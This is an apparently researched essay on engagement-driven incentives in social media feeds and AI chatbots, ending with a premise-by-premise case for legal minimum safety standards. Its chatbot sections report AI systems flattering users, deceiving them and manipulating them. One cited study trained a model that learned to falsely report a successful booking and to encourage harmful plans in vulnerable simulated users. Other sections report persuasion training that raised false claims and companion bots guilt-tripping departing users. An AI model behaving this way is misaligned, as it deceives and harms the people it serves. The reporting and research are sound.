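Companies can be stuck in a similar way. Suppose that two platforms, A and B, compete for the same users. Each can show restraint, for example by demoting posts that mainly provoke angry replies, or it can promote whatever holds attention. The invented profits are:

| | B restrained | B unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| A restrained | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 70, B earns 120 |
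| A unrestrained | A earns 120, B earns 70 | A earns 85, B earns 85 |

If B is restrained, A earns 120 by giving up restraint and 100 by keeping it. If B is unrestrained, A earns 85 by giving up restraint and 70 by keeping it. A therefore does better without restraint whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both give it up and earn 85 each, although they would earn 100 each if both kept it. A promise to stay restrained wouldn't help much, because each company would gain 20 by breaking it while the other kept its word.

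*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) reaches a similar result with a formal model in which addictive features make a service less pleasant overall but harder to put down. When people have little spare time, these features mostly draw users' time away from competitors, and more competition makes every service worse. If the features are also expensive enough to develop, all the platforms would earn more under a shared cap on addictiveness.

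Competition can also weaken moderation. Sasaki and Langbort (2024), in *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms*, suggest that platforms hesitate to enforce strict rules partly because users may move to a laxer rival. But in their model, a popular platform can sometimes be strict without losing users, depending on how posts spread and how close-knit its communities are. According to *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, more competition for attention can lead to looser moderation.

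Now change one number, so that each platform earns 110 when both are unrestrained. Neither has any more reason to hold back than before, since 120 still beats 100 and 110 still beats 70. But this time the companies gain from the outcome, with 220 between them instead of 200. If each unrestrained platform also does 30 of harm to outsiders, the total is 220 − 60 = 160, against 200 under restraint. The companies are 20 better off and everyone else is 60 worse off. (These totals leave out any gain or loss to users.)

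Companies' attitudes to regulation should differ between the two versions. When unrestrained competition pays 85, each company would gain 15 from a rule that held both to restraint, so it should welcome the rule if the regulator also enforces it against its rival. When unrestrained competition pays 110, each company would lose 10 under the same rule and should oppose it. Companies' public statements don't reliably show which version applies, since a large company might support a rule only because smaller competitors would find it harder to afford.

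Some evidence fits the version in which the companies lose. In the 2022 experiment that hid toxic posts, people moved nearly all of the time they saved to other sites. If that is typical, hostile content mostly moves attention between platforms and adds little to the total. Jiménez Durán and his co-authors found that people used moderated platforms more after Germany's law took effect, when the large platforms had to tighten moderation at the same time. But neither study measured what the companies would earn if they all showed restraint, so the other version remains possible.

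### Why a monopolist may be no better

If one company owned both platforms, it would choose the feeds that earned more in total. If unrestrained feeds earned 85 per platform, it would choose restraint and earn 200 instead of 170. If they earned 110 per platform, it would choose unrestrained feeds, as two rivals would, and earn 220. Combining the platforms would stop them from hurting each other's earnings, but it would give the owner no reason to care about the 60 of harm to outsiders.

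A monopolist can also treat its users worse than competing platforms would. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a monopolist whose users have plenty of spare time adds addictive features until the service is barely worth joining. Competing platforms have to add fewer, because a user who drops one still has the others. When users have little spare time, the monopolist doesn't need such features, because users already give it all the time they have. So breaking up a dominant company could help users or hurt them, depending on how much extra time a more addictive feed can get from them.

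Bursztyn and colleagues also doubt that having more platforms would free people from collective traps. Someone who feels obliged to be on one app because of their friends might then feel obliged to be on three.

### User protest

Some users stay and try to change what a platform recommends. Readers on TikTok, for instance, have organized to engage more with marginalized authors whom they believe the algorithm suppresses. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 people who use platforms with recommendations and found that 32 had engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

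They then modelled such a campaign. A recommendation system with limited data learns the majority's tastes well but may miss those of a small group, and so recommends popular items that the group doesn't want. If enough people in the majority deliberately engage with a niche item, the system starts recommending it to the people who like it. Under the model's conditions, nobody's recommendations get worse.

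The campaign also benefits a platform that maximizes engagement. If 10,000 protesters each add 3 units of engagement, the platform's payoff rises by 30,000. This follows almost directly, because Fedorova and colleagues define the payoff as total engagement and the protest consists of engaging more. Such a protest can help people with unusual tastes, but, like arguing under a hostile post, it doesn't make engagement-based ranking less profitable.

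A boycott would reduce engagement, so the result doesn't apply to it. But anyone who joins one gives up the platform while most other people still use it, and the students wanted to be paid about $50 a month to do that.

### Switching apps and starting new ones

The best evidence that users can easily switch comes from the lawsuit that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed against Meta in 2020, alleging an illegal monopoly in personal social networking. On 18 November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta currently holds a monopoly, according to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. He found that Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube.

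According to A&O Shearman's *Meta “Holds No Monopoly” And Defeats FTC Antitrust Lawsuit*, the court's evidence that people move their time between these apps included a randomized experiment with payments, outages at Meta and YouTube, India's ban on TikTok, and TikTok's brief shutdown in the United States. ITIF's *Economic Experiments Weaken FTC's Case Against Meta* (2025) adds that advertisers largely switched to Meta during the US shutdown. The FTC invoked the "cellophane fallacy" in reply, arguing that if a monopolist has already made its product expensive or unpleasant, people may switch to poor substitutes they would otherwise have ignored.

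A ban or an outage removes an app for everyone at once, so it is weak evidence of how hard it is for one person to leave while their friends stay. The payment experiment is better evidence, but people who were paid to leave might not have left otherwise.

Steptoe's *Musings on Meta* quotes Boasberg's finding that the four apps had "evolved to have nearly identical" features. Someone who leaves Instagram because its short videos keep them up at night will find the same kind of feed on TikTok and YouTube. Easy switching pressures platforms to match their rivals, and it encourages restraint only if a rival offers it and people choose that rival.

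Before the ruling, O'Grady and Scott Morton (2025) had argued that Meta could announce an end to third-party fact-checking only because it had monopoly power. They asked readers to imagine Coca-Cola announcing that it would stop spending money on the quality and safety of its drinks. If Boasberg is right, Meta faced real competition when it made that decision, and competition did not prevent it. Perhaps many users didn't value fact-checking, or perhaps they couldn't judge how losing it would affect their feeds.

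New networks do appear, despite the advantages of the old ones. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023) lists Gab, Parler, Truth Social, Bluesky, Mastodon and Threads as challengers to Twitter, and describes competition between platforms as a market for rules, in which people join the communities whose rules they prefer. In its model, a platform can win users from a rival that is better at personalizing feeds. People who want a calmer feed can therefore switch to a network such as Bluesky, which lets them choose their feeds.

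This market serves the people who take part in it. Someone who enjoys attacks on refugees can choose a network that allows such attacks, and refugees have no say in that choice. Rendo's *Excessive Content Moderation* models a mainstream platform funded by ads alongside an unmoderated one. When the mainstream platform becomes stricter, some users take their extreme posts to the other. If people strongly prefer to be where others are, the mainstream platform may already moderate more than is best for society, because it wants to please advertisers. Stricter moderation on one platform can therefore shift some posts that harm outsiders to another platform instead of preventing them.

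## AI chatbots and generated content built to hold attention

Because a chatbot writes its own answers, it can tailor each one to a single person, using what that person has just said and sometimes what it has stored from earlier conversations. A company that wanted to keep someone talking could have its software write suitable content instead of waiting for someone to post it.

Chatbots probably also hold people's attention differently than feeds do. Angry posts hold attention in a feed partly because people reply to the author and then to each other. In a private conversation there is nobody else to argue with, and agreeing with someone is often the easiest way to please them, so the main worry about chatbots is sycophancy rather than outrage.

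### How training on approval can reward flattery

To train a chatbot on approval, a developer collects people's ratings of answers, trains a second model to predict those ratings, and adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get high predicted ratings. The second model, called the reward model, can score answers that nobody has rated.

Companies usually combine several scores when they train a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists scores for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and for whether users like it. The weight of each score shapes how the chatbot behaves, much as X's weights shape its feed.

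Suppose someone describes a quarrel with their sister and asks who was right. The chatbot can say that both were partly at fault, or that the sister was being unreasonable. The scores below are invented, and the total counts only accuracy and approval:

| Answer | Accuracy | Approval | Total if approval counts for 30% | Total if approval counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
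| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The flattering answer scores higher once approval counts for more than 60% of the total, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering chatbot.

Training can also turn raters' slight preference into a strong tendency in the chatbot. If 55% of raters prefer the flattering answer, the reward model will tend to score it higher, and training will then push the chatbot towards flattery on similar questions. The chatbot may flatter far more than 55% of the people who ask them.

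### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI released an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, adjustments to memory, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In the invented example, that would mean giving approval more weight. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no actual weights, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

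OpenAI's tests before the launch did not catch the problem. The new version did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But a model trained to win users' approval should do well in a test of whether users approve. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

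By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Facebook, by comparison, gave weight to angry reactions for three years. But OpenAI's update was bad enough to cause a public backlash within days, and a milder increase in flattery might have lasted much longer.

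In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later, longer account, it said it would add sycophancy tests and block launches over a model's behaviour even when users in its trials liked the model.

### Models that target vulnerable users

Most people could see that the April update was flattering them. A chatbot that manipulated only a few users would be harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a chatbot on user approval can produce this kind of selective manipulation.

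The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the chatbot on the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers, then repeated the process with new ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Simulated users couldn't see the tool and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users in therapy-style conversations wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because they gave it good ratings when it did.

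Few real users would reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The text introducing these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged these users' harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. A model gets the most approval this way when some users reward good advice and others reward bad advice.

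Tests that average over all users can miss this. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather.

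Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, which were up to three times as large. They used only simulated users, designed to reward harmful answers. Their experiments therefore show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in products. Commercial developers also use other reward signals, which may prevent such manipulation.

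### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots flatter people who ask for personal advice, then tested the effects on users. The 11 language models studied endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advice-givers did. When users described harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature, 47% of the models' responses that took a clear position endorsed those acts.

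The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. They chose only posts where the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. A model that answered at random would side with the writer about half the time, so this figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

The ELEPHANT benchmark gives better evidence because it checks whether models side with both people in a conflict. *When the market asks no price* reports that they did so in 48% of cases. Random answers would do so about a quarter of the time.

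These figures describe older chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran the tests in their 2025 preprint between March and August of that year, and the newest model they tested was GPT-5. Companies have since released several generations of models, which may flatter people more or less than the ones tested.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how flattery affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a conflict and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the difference between people who got sycophantic replies and people who got critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

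| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a friendlier tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic replies.

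The experiments had no neutral chatbot. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other as unjustified. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than flattery making them more confident. The real conflicts were also ambiguous, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right. The main results concern what people said they would do after a single conversation, not what they later did.

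Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and, in the live chat, said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. Some described the flattery as objective or honest. If people prefer flattering chatbots without recognizing the flattery, competition between chatbots won't remove it. Someone who never gets an apology from a chatbot user also has no say in which chatbot that user chooses.

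### Models trained to win over an audience

People also use language models to write advertisements, campaign messages and social media posts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models learn from an audience's choices. They had two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles.

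OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 audience members with different life stories. Each one read two versions of a message, commented on them and picked a favourite. The researchers then trained the writing model on the winning messages and, in one version of the method, also on the comments. They tested the trained model against the original on 1,024 new items per contest and used GPT-4o to check both models' messages for false claims.

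These are the results of training with comments. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of contests.

| Contest | Model | Contests won after training | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
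| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 false posts in 1,024 to about 49. One false post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. The models' social media posts also became slightly more likely to encourage unsafe behaviour, including Llama's, even though they became more accurate.

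Some of the increases are too small to mean much. Llama's 14% rise in misleading sales pitches amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. When the researchers checked the original model's pitches three times, the share they flagged ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so chance could explain the rise.

The results also depended on the audience. When GPT-4o-mini simulated people described only by facts such as age, income and education, training still made the models more persuasive. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language again became more common, but false claims in campaign messages didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

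Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This shows that the pitches appealed to people, but not that lying helped. El and Zou point out that real audiences know things the simulated ones don't and may punish invented claims. A buyer who finds out that a phone case isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review, but few readers would check a death toll.

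The experiment automates what some creators on X already do by hand, which is to try different posts and repeat the ones that get attention. When the researchers tried to repeat the training through OpenAI's own service, a safeguard blocked them from training a model on election content. They found no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

### Companion apps and loneliness

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Many users come for the relationship itself, so making the chatbot more affectionate improves the product and also makes it harder to leave.

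Some apps try to stop people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot answered with an emotional appeal, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they were about to miss something. In the paper's experiments, these replies increased how much people wrote after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase better than enjoyment did. This closely resembles the temptation in Kleinberg's model, where people stay after deciding they have had enough.

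Whether companions make people lonelier is less clear. De Freitas and his co-authors found in other experiments that talking to one reduced loneliness in the short term, about as much as talking to another person did. Over longer periods, loneliness and heavy use tend to go together, but this may be because lonely people have more reason to use a companion.

Even a large experiment with ChatGPT couldn't separate these explanations. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and spent less time with others. But the researchers randomly assigned only whether people typed or talked and the kind of topics they discussed. Participants chose how long to chat, and there was no comparison group without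 a chatbot. Measuring the effect of heavy use would require changing how much people use a companion chatbot and following them for months.

The same problem affects research on delusions. *Characterizing the spiral* cites a study by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue when a chatbot endorsed users' delusions or told them they had grand significance. The endorsement may have kept users talking, or users with stronger delusions may have talked for longer and drawn more endorsement.

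The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* separates risks that researchers have observed from those they infer from companies' incentives. The risks it counts as observed are emotional reliance among some heavy users and unsafe replies in conversations about mental health. It treats the inferred risks as hypotheses, not as established harms to the population. That seems right for most claims about AI companions and loneliness, although lawsuits against chatbot companies describe severe harm to individual users.

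### Feeds of generated video

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Sora, an app with a feed of short AI-generated videos, and Meta launched a similar feed called Vibes. Such feeds can rank posts, as other social media does, and also generate new ones. If a video of a talking cat holds people's attention, a company could generate a hundred variations, keep the one that people watch longest, and then generate variations of that one. On TikTok, creators have to make the variations themselves, and each video takes much longer.

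OpenAI said at launch that it was not optimizing Sora's feed for time spent. By default, the feed favoured people the user followed and videos likely to inspire the user to make their own. The app would also ask users about their wellbeing from time to time and offer to adjust their feed.

Some observers still saw the influence of social media in Sora. Fidji Simo, who joined OpenAI to run its consumer products in 2025, had led the launch of advertising in Facebook's news feed and later ran the Facebook app. Jim Louderback, who edits a newsletter about creators, said in Digiday that he could see "her fingerprints" on Sora, which he meant as praise. His impression doesn't show what Sora's ranking maximized. Checking that would require the ranking code and weights, or experiments on Sora's users like the ones on X and Facebook.

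### Advertising in ChatGPT

In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, which cost $8 a month when it launched in the US. Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement that its more expensive plans would not have ads.

OpenAI's advertising business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that the number of advertisers had passed 100,000, up from 20,000 in late August.

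In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue had risen from $2 billion before the Cyber Monday sales to $3 billion after them (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). Even the holiday rate is less than a tenth of the total revenue OpenAI expects for 2026, about $35 billion. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so the holiday rate is also less than $3 per user a year, which leaves plenty of room for growth.

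OpenAI has promised that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers, that it will keep conversations private from advertisers, and that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Manton Reece (2026), a software developer, doubted that these promises would last, writing, "Once you're making money with ads, it's hard not to optimize for more ads." In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads. But users who trust ChatGPT might not notice if ads began to affect its answers.

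The promise about time may be easier to keep than Reece suggests, because a longer conversation isn't always worth more to an advertiser. In an invented example, an hour of talking about a break-up might cost OpenAI five cents in computing and contain nothing advertisers want to appear beside, while five minutes of comparing laptops might cost half a cent and bring in ten cents. OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. Search engines earn money in much the same way. OpenAI may therefore be more tempted to steer people towards shopping, or towards advertisers' products, than to keep them talking.

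But someone who confides in it every evening will probably ask it about laptops too, so OpenAI still gains from making ChatGPT a habit. The promise also covers only time spent. A company can train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings, or choose the version people return to most, without setting a target for minutes. In 2025, OpenAI looked at ratings and "usage patterns" when it tested new versions. Outsiders can't check what the company now optimizes unless it publishes its reward signals and their weights, as X has done for its feed.

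Anthropic, which has kept Claude free of ads, raised the issue in its Super Bowl commercials in February 2026. AIChief reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic "dishonest" and said it made an expensive product for "rich people", while OpenAI was committed to free access. Both companies were defending their own business models, but Altman has a point about access. Many people might rather give up a chatbot than pay for it, as in the simulated Facebook without ads.

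### How far the comparison with social media holds

Removing ads wouldn't remove the incentive to flatter users. OpenAI released its sycophantic update nine months before it announced any advertising, when ChatGPT's revenue came mainly from subscriptions. A subscriber who enjoys flattery is more likely to renew, and paying users can rate flattering responses more highly, just as free users do.

Paying customers want accuracy when they can check it. A business that uses a model to write software finds out quickly if the code doesn't run, and can switch to a competitor. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to make their models accurate about code, figures and documents. Advice about a marriage or a quarrel can't be tested this way, so the customer may never learn that it was bad, and in Cheng's experiments people trusted the flattering advice more. A company could satisfy both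 kinds of customer with a model that is accurate about code but flatters users who ask for personal advice.

Leaving a chatbot is also easier in one respect than leaving Instagram, because a user's friends don't have to move too. The social pressure that kept students on TikTok is much weaker for a private assistant. People stay with a chatbot for more personal reasons, such as the details it has stored about them or, on a companion app, their attachment to a particular character. A competitor can't copy a user's history with the chatbot, even if it copies the features.

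Most of the harm from a sycophantic chatbot probably falls on the person using it, whereas a hateful post can endanger people who never see it. The case for regulating chatbots therefore relies more on hidden risks, weak self-control and the protection of children than on harm to strangers. A chatbot can still harm other people, for example by taking the user's side in a quarrel with a partner or colleague, or by encouraging the user to commit violence.

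Chatbots are also harder to study from outside. Conversations are private and often intimate, so fewer people will share them than will let a browser extension record their feed. If a chatbot behaved badly with only 2% of its users, a random sample of 100 users would include none of them about 13% of the time. A sample of volunteers could miss them more often, because people who depend on a chatbot may be the least willing to let a stranger read what they tell it.

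## The argument for a legal minimum, premise by premise

A minimum safety standard is a legally enforceable level of protection that every covered service must meet. A company can exceed the standard but can't fall below it, even when it is losing users to a riskier rival.

Some policies resemble a legal minimum but cannot be enforced. In November 2025 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, encouraged platforms to interrupt people before they share abuse and to stop paying for abusive posts. These measures were voluntary, as Tech and Social Cohesion noted in *Misogyny by Design* (2026), so a platform that ignored them broke no rule. Australia's Basic Online Safety Expectations were government-backed but also unenforceable. A review of Australia's law found that they were no longer enough, even alongside enforceable industry codes, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty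 of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026).

A content ban covers particular material, such as intimate images shared without consent. A platform can remove every such image promptly and still run a feed that rewards quarrels. The Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) instead proposes a duty that targets systemic failures, and the regulator would not usually investigate individual posts under it. An age ban keeps children off a service but leaves it unchanged for everyone else. The UK government hopes to pass one for under-16s before Christmas 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026).

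### Three forms of standard

A standard can apply to a company's results, its planning or its product. The examples in this table are invented:

| Form | Example | What the regulator has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome standard | At most 1 in 10,000 items shown to minors may promote self-harm | How often minors see such items |
| Process standard | Before changing its ranking, a platform must assess the risks and reduce them | Whether the assessment was honest and the company acted on it |
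| Design rule | No autoplay for minors | Whether autoplay is off |

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when each form is likely to work, though it uses different names for them. Outcome standards suit harms that a regulator can measure cheaply. Design rules suit industries where companies work in similar ways and their technology changes slowly. Process standards become more attractive when harm is hard to measure and companies differ or their technology changes quickly.

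Food safety is one of their examples. American inspectors used to check meat by sight and smell, a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each, monitor it and correct any failure. The plants chose the limits and methods themselves, and inspectors could examine their plans and records.

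Social media mostly resembles the meat plants. A regulator could count the self-harm posts a teenager sees, but could hardly measure how much of the teenager's depression they caused. Platforms also differ from one another and often change how they rank posts. Autoplay is an exception. It works in much the same way on every platform, so a design rule is practical.

### The five claims

The case for a legal minimum has five steps:

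1. Engagement incentives produce real harm.
2. Much of this harm falls on people who cannot avoid it.
3. Companies will not fix the problem on their own.
4. A regulator can specify a floor that reduces the harm at an acceptable cost.
5. A floor does better than the alternatives.

The evidence that engagement incentives make feeds more harmful is stronger than the evidence that the feeds then harm people. Engagement-based ranking showed people more hostile posts on Twitter, Facebook and Bluesky, but most experiments found little or no average effect on users. Hateful posts seem to have contributed to attacks on refugees in Germany, though nobody has measured how many of those posts spread because of ranking. A few users may suffer far more than the average user, and short experiments would probably miss them.

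Some people clearly can't avoid the harm, including victims who don't use the platform and students who stay on an app because their friends do. It is harder to show that much of the harm falls on such people, because no study has measured their share of it.

Companies do fix some problems themselves. Facebook took three years to stop counting angry reactions. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, but it was facing a public backlash. Either company could go back to its old methods if competition became fiercer. A legal minimum could bring such fixes about sooner and make them permanent.

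### Setting a floor with limited knowledge

Regulators usually know less than a company does about its ranking system, so a well-meant rule can do harm. When researchers hid toxic posts from users in 2024 and 2025, the users' anxiety and depression got worse. A 2024 rule requiring platforms to hide such posts could have had the same effect, though it would have seemed sensible at the time.

*No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (Belgroun, Michel and Gandon, 2025) argues that governments should act before the evidence is complete. It cites the writer James Williams, who compared waiting for proof to checking that an approaching army has bullets in its guns. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who wants certainty before any regulation, but it doesn't help a regulator choose between remedies that may also be harmful.

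The regulator can leave the choice of remedy to the platform, though, by requiring it to test ways of reducing a risk, hand over the results and adopt a method that works. Platforms already run experiments on their ranking, so much of this information exists or would take little extra work to produce.

Some fixes seem to reduce engagement very little, since users' activity did not measurably change when Facebook stopped counting the angry reaction in 2020. But Facebook's data scientists had linked the reaction to harmful posts a year before that. Because the company had already assessed the risk, a duty only to assess risks would not have been enough.

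Coglianese and Lazer's model shows how a duty to plan differs from a duty to act. Suppose a company thinks that studying a problem has a 10% chance of saving it $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the company, so it won't pay $150,000 for one. A duty to plan makes it do the study anyway, and if the study finds the saving, the company will want to take it. But if the study finds a fix that is good for the public and costs the company money, the company won't carry it out unless the law also requires it to.

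This is the main danger of box-ticking. A Massachusetts law requires firms to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, but it doesn't require them to follow their plans, and it keeps the plans from the public. A process standard for feeds would need to make platforms act on what they found and let regulators or outside auditors see enough of the data to notice a convenient omission.

Design rules are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but they become outdated quickly. A ban on autoplay does nothing about a companion chatbot that makes people feel guilty for saying goodbye. Detailed rules can also discourage companies from looking for better methods. The Australian review preferred a broad duty partly because it would cover technology that doesn't exist yet, but the broadest duties are also the easiest to meet with paperwork. A sensible compromise would put the broad duty in the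 law and let a regulator add design rules under it, each with a date by which the regulator must renew or drop it.

### What economists say about minimum quality

Economists have studied minimum standards for decades, mostly in markets where people pay for a product or a professional's services. Hayne Leland showed in 1979 that quality tends to fall when buyers can't judge it, because good and bad products then sell for the same price and sellers have little reason to pay for quality. A legal minimum removes the worst products, but Leland found that this leaves people better off only in some markets.

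Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that a standard may or may not be desirable. But he showed that under different assumptions about suppliers' costs, markets with hidden quality do not always produce too little of it. A feed's hidden risks are therefore not enough to justify a legal minimum.

Leland also recognized that certification would probably do better than a compulsory standard, according to a summary by Healthcare Economist. Certification lets people identify good products and leaves the rest on sale for anyone who prefers them. A "calm feed" label could help someone choose an app, but it would do nothing for a refugee whose attackers prefer an uncertified one, and little for a student whose friends all use one.

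A floor can also affect companies that already exceed it, as Ronnen showed in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991). When the law forces a low-quality seller to improve, its product becomes more like the high-quality seller's, and the two compete harder on price. The high-quality seller improves its product too, to stay different, but the gap between them still narrows. Prices fall relative to quality, and in Ronnen's model every buyer is better off.

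The result depends on how companies compete. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) assumes that companies choose how much to sell instead of what to charge, and finds that a mild standard always reduces total welfare. Neither model fits a free feed well, because users give their attention instead of money. Nobody knows whether a minimum safety standard would lead platforms to show fewer ads or more.

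*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) examines a closer case, a limit on advertising in AI chatbots. It finds that making the limit slightly stricter than the company would choose raises the combined gains of users and the company only if ads degrade the service extremely badly. Otherwise, the company loses more than users gain. A much stricter limit might give a different result, and the calculation covers only users and the company. The case for a legal minimum is therefore stronger when a product harms outsiders than when it only annoys its users.

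### Costs, and who can afford them

The two invented platforms that compete for the same users can show what a floor does when outsiders are at risk. Each platform earns 100 if both are restrained, and an unrestrained platform does 30 of harm to outsiders. The law now requires both to show restraint:

| | Each earned 85 unrestrained | Each earned 110 unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the two companies' combined profit | +30 | −20 |
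| Harm that outsiders are spared | +60 | +60 |
| Net gain before compliance costs | +90 | +40 |
| Compliance costs at 25 per company | −50 | −50 |
| Net gain after compliance costs | +40 | −10 |

In the right-hand column, a compliance cost of 25 per company wipes out the net gain of 40. The floor is worth having only if compliance costs less than 20 per company. In the left-hand column, the floor is still worth having at a cost of 25, but each company would earn 75, down from 85, and would probably lobby against it.

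Compliance costs can also shut out competitors. A new platform that expects to earn 15 won't open if compliance costs 25. Large companies might therefore welcome an expensive rule, and they have the staff to help write it. Leland found that an industry allowed to set its own standards is likely to set them too high. Letting the regulator set the minimum reduces this risk, but the regulator will still rely on the companies for much of its information.

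Scaling the cost to a company's size also helps. If compliance cost each company a quarter of its earnings, the two large platforms would still pay 25 each, but the newcomer would pay 3.75 and keep 11.25.

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies to more than 100,000 sites and apps, including some run by very small businesses, according to Ofcom's *Online safety business survey research summary*. The UK government's *Online Safety Act enactment impact assessment* estimated that regulators' fees alone would cost businesses £539 million over ten years.

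The Act covered a London cycling forum that ran on donations of a few hundred pounds a month. Its administrator told users that compliance would probably cost tens of thousands of pounds and that the personal liability was too great, according to Computing's *Online Safety Act's obligations spark concern among small site owners*. If donations came to £300 a month, a £20,000 bill would use up more than five years of them. The press later reported that the cycling forum and a forum for hamster owners had closed.

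The administrator's figure was a guess about future costs, and Ofcom has since tried to make compliance easier. Its *Helping small services navigate the Online Safety Act* offers a free step-by-step toolkit, but this doesn't remove volunteers' fear of a penalty they can't pay.

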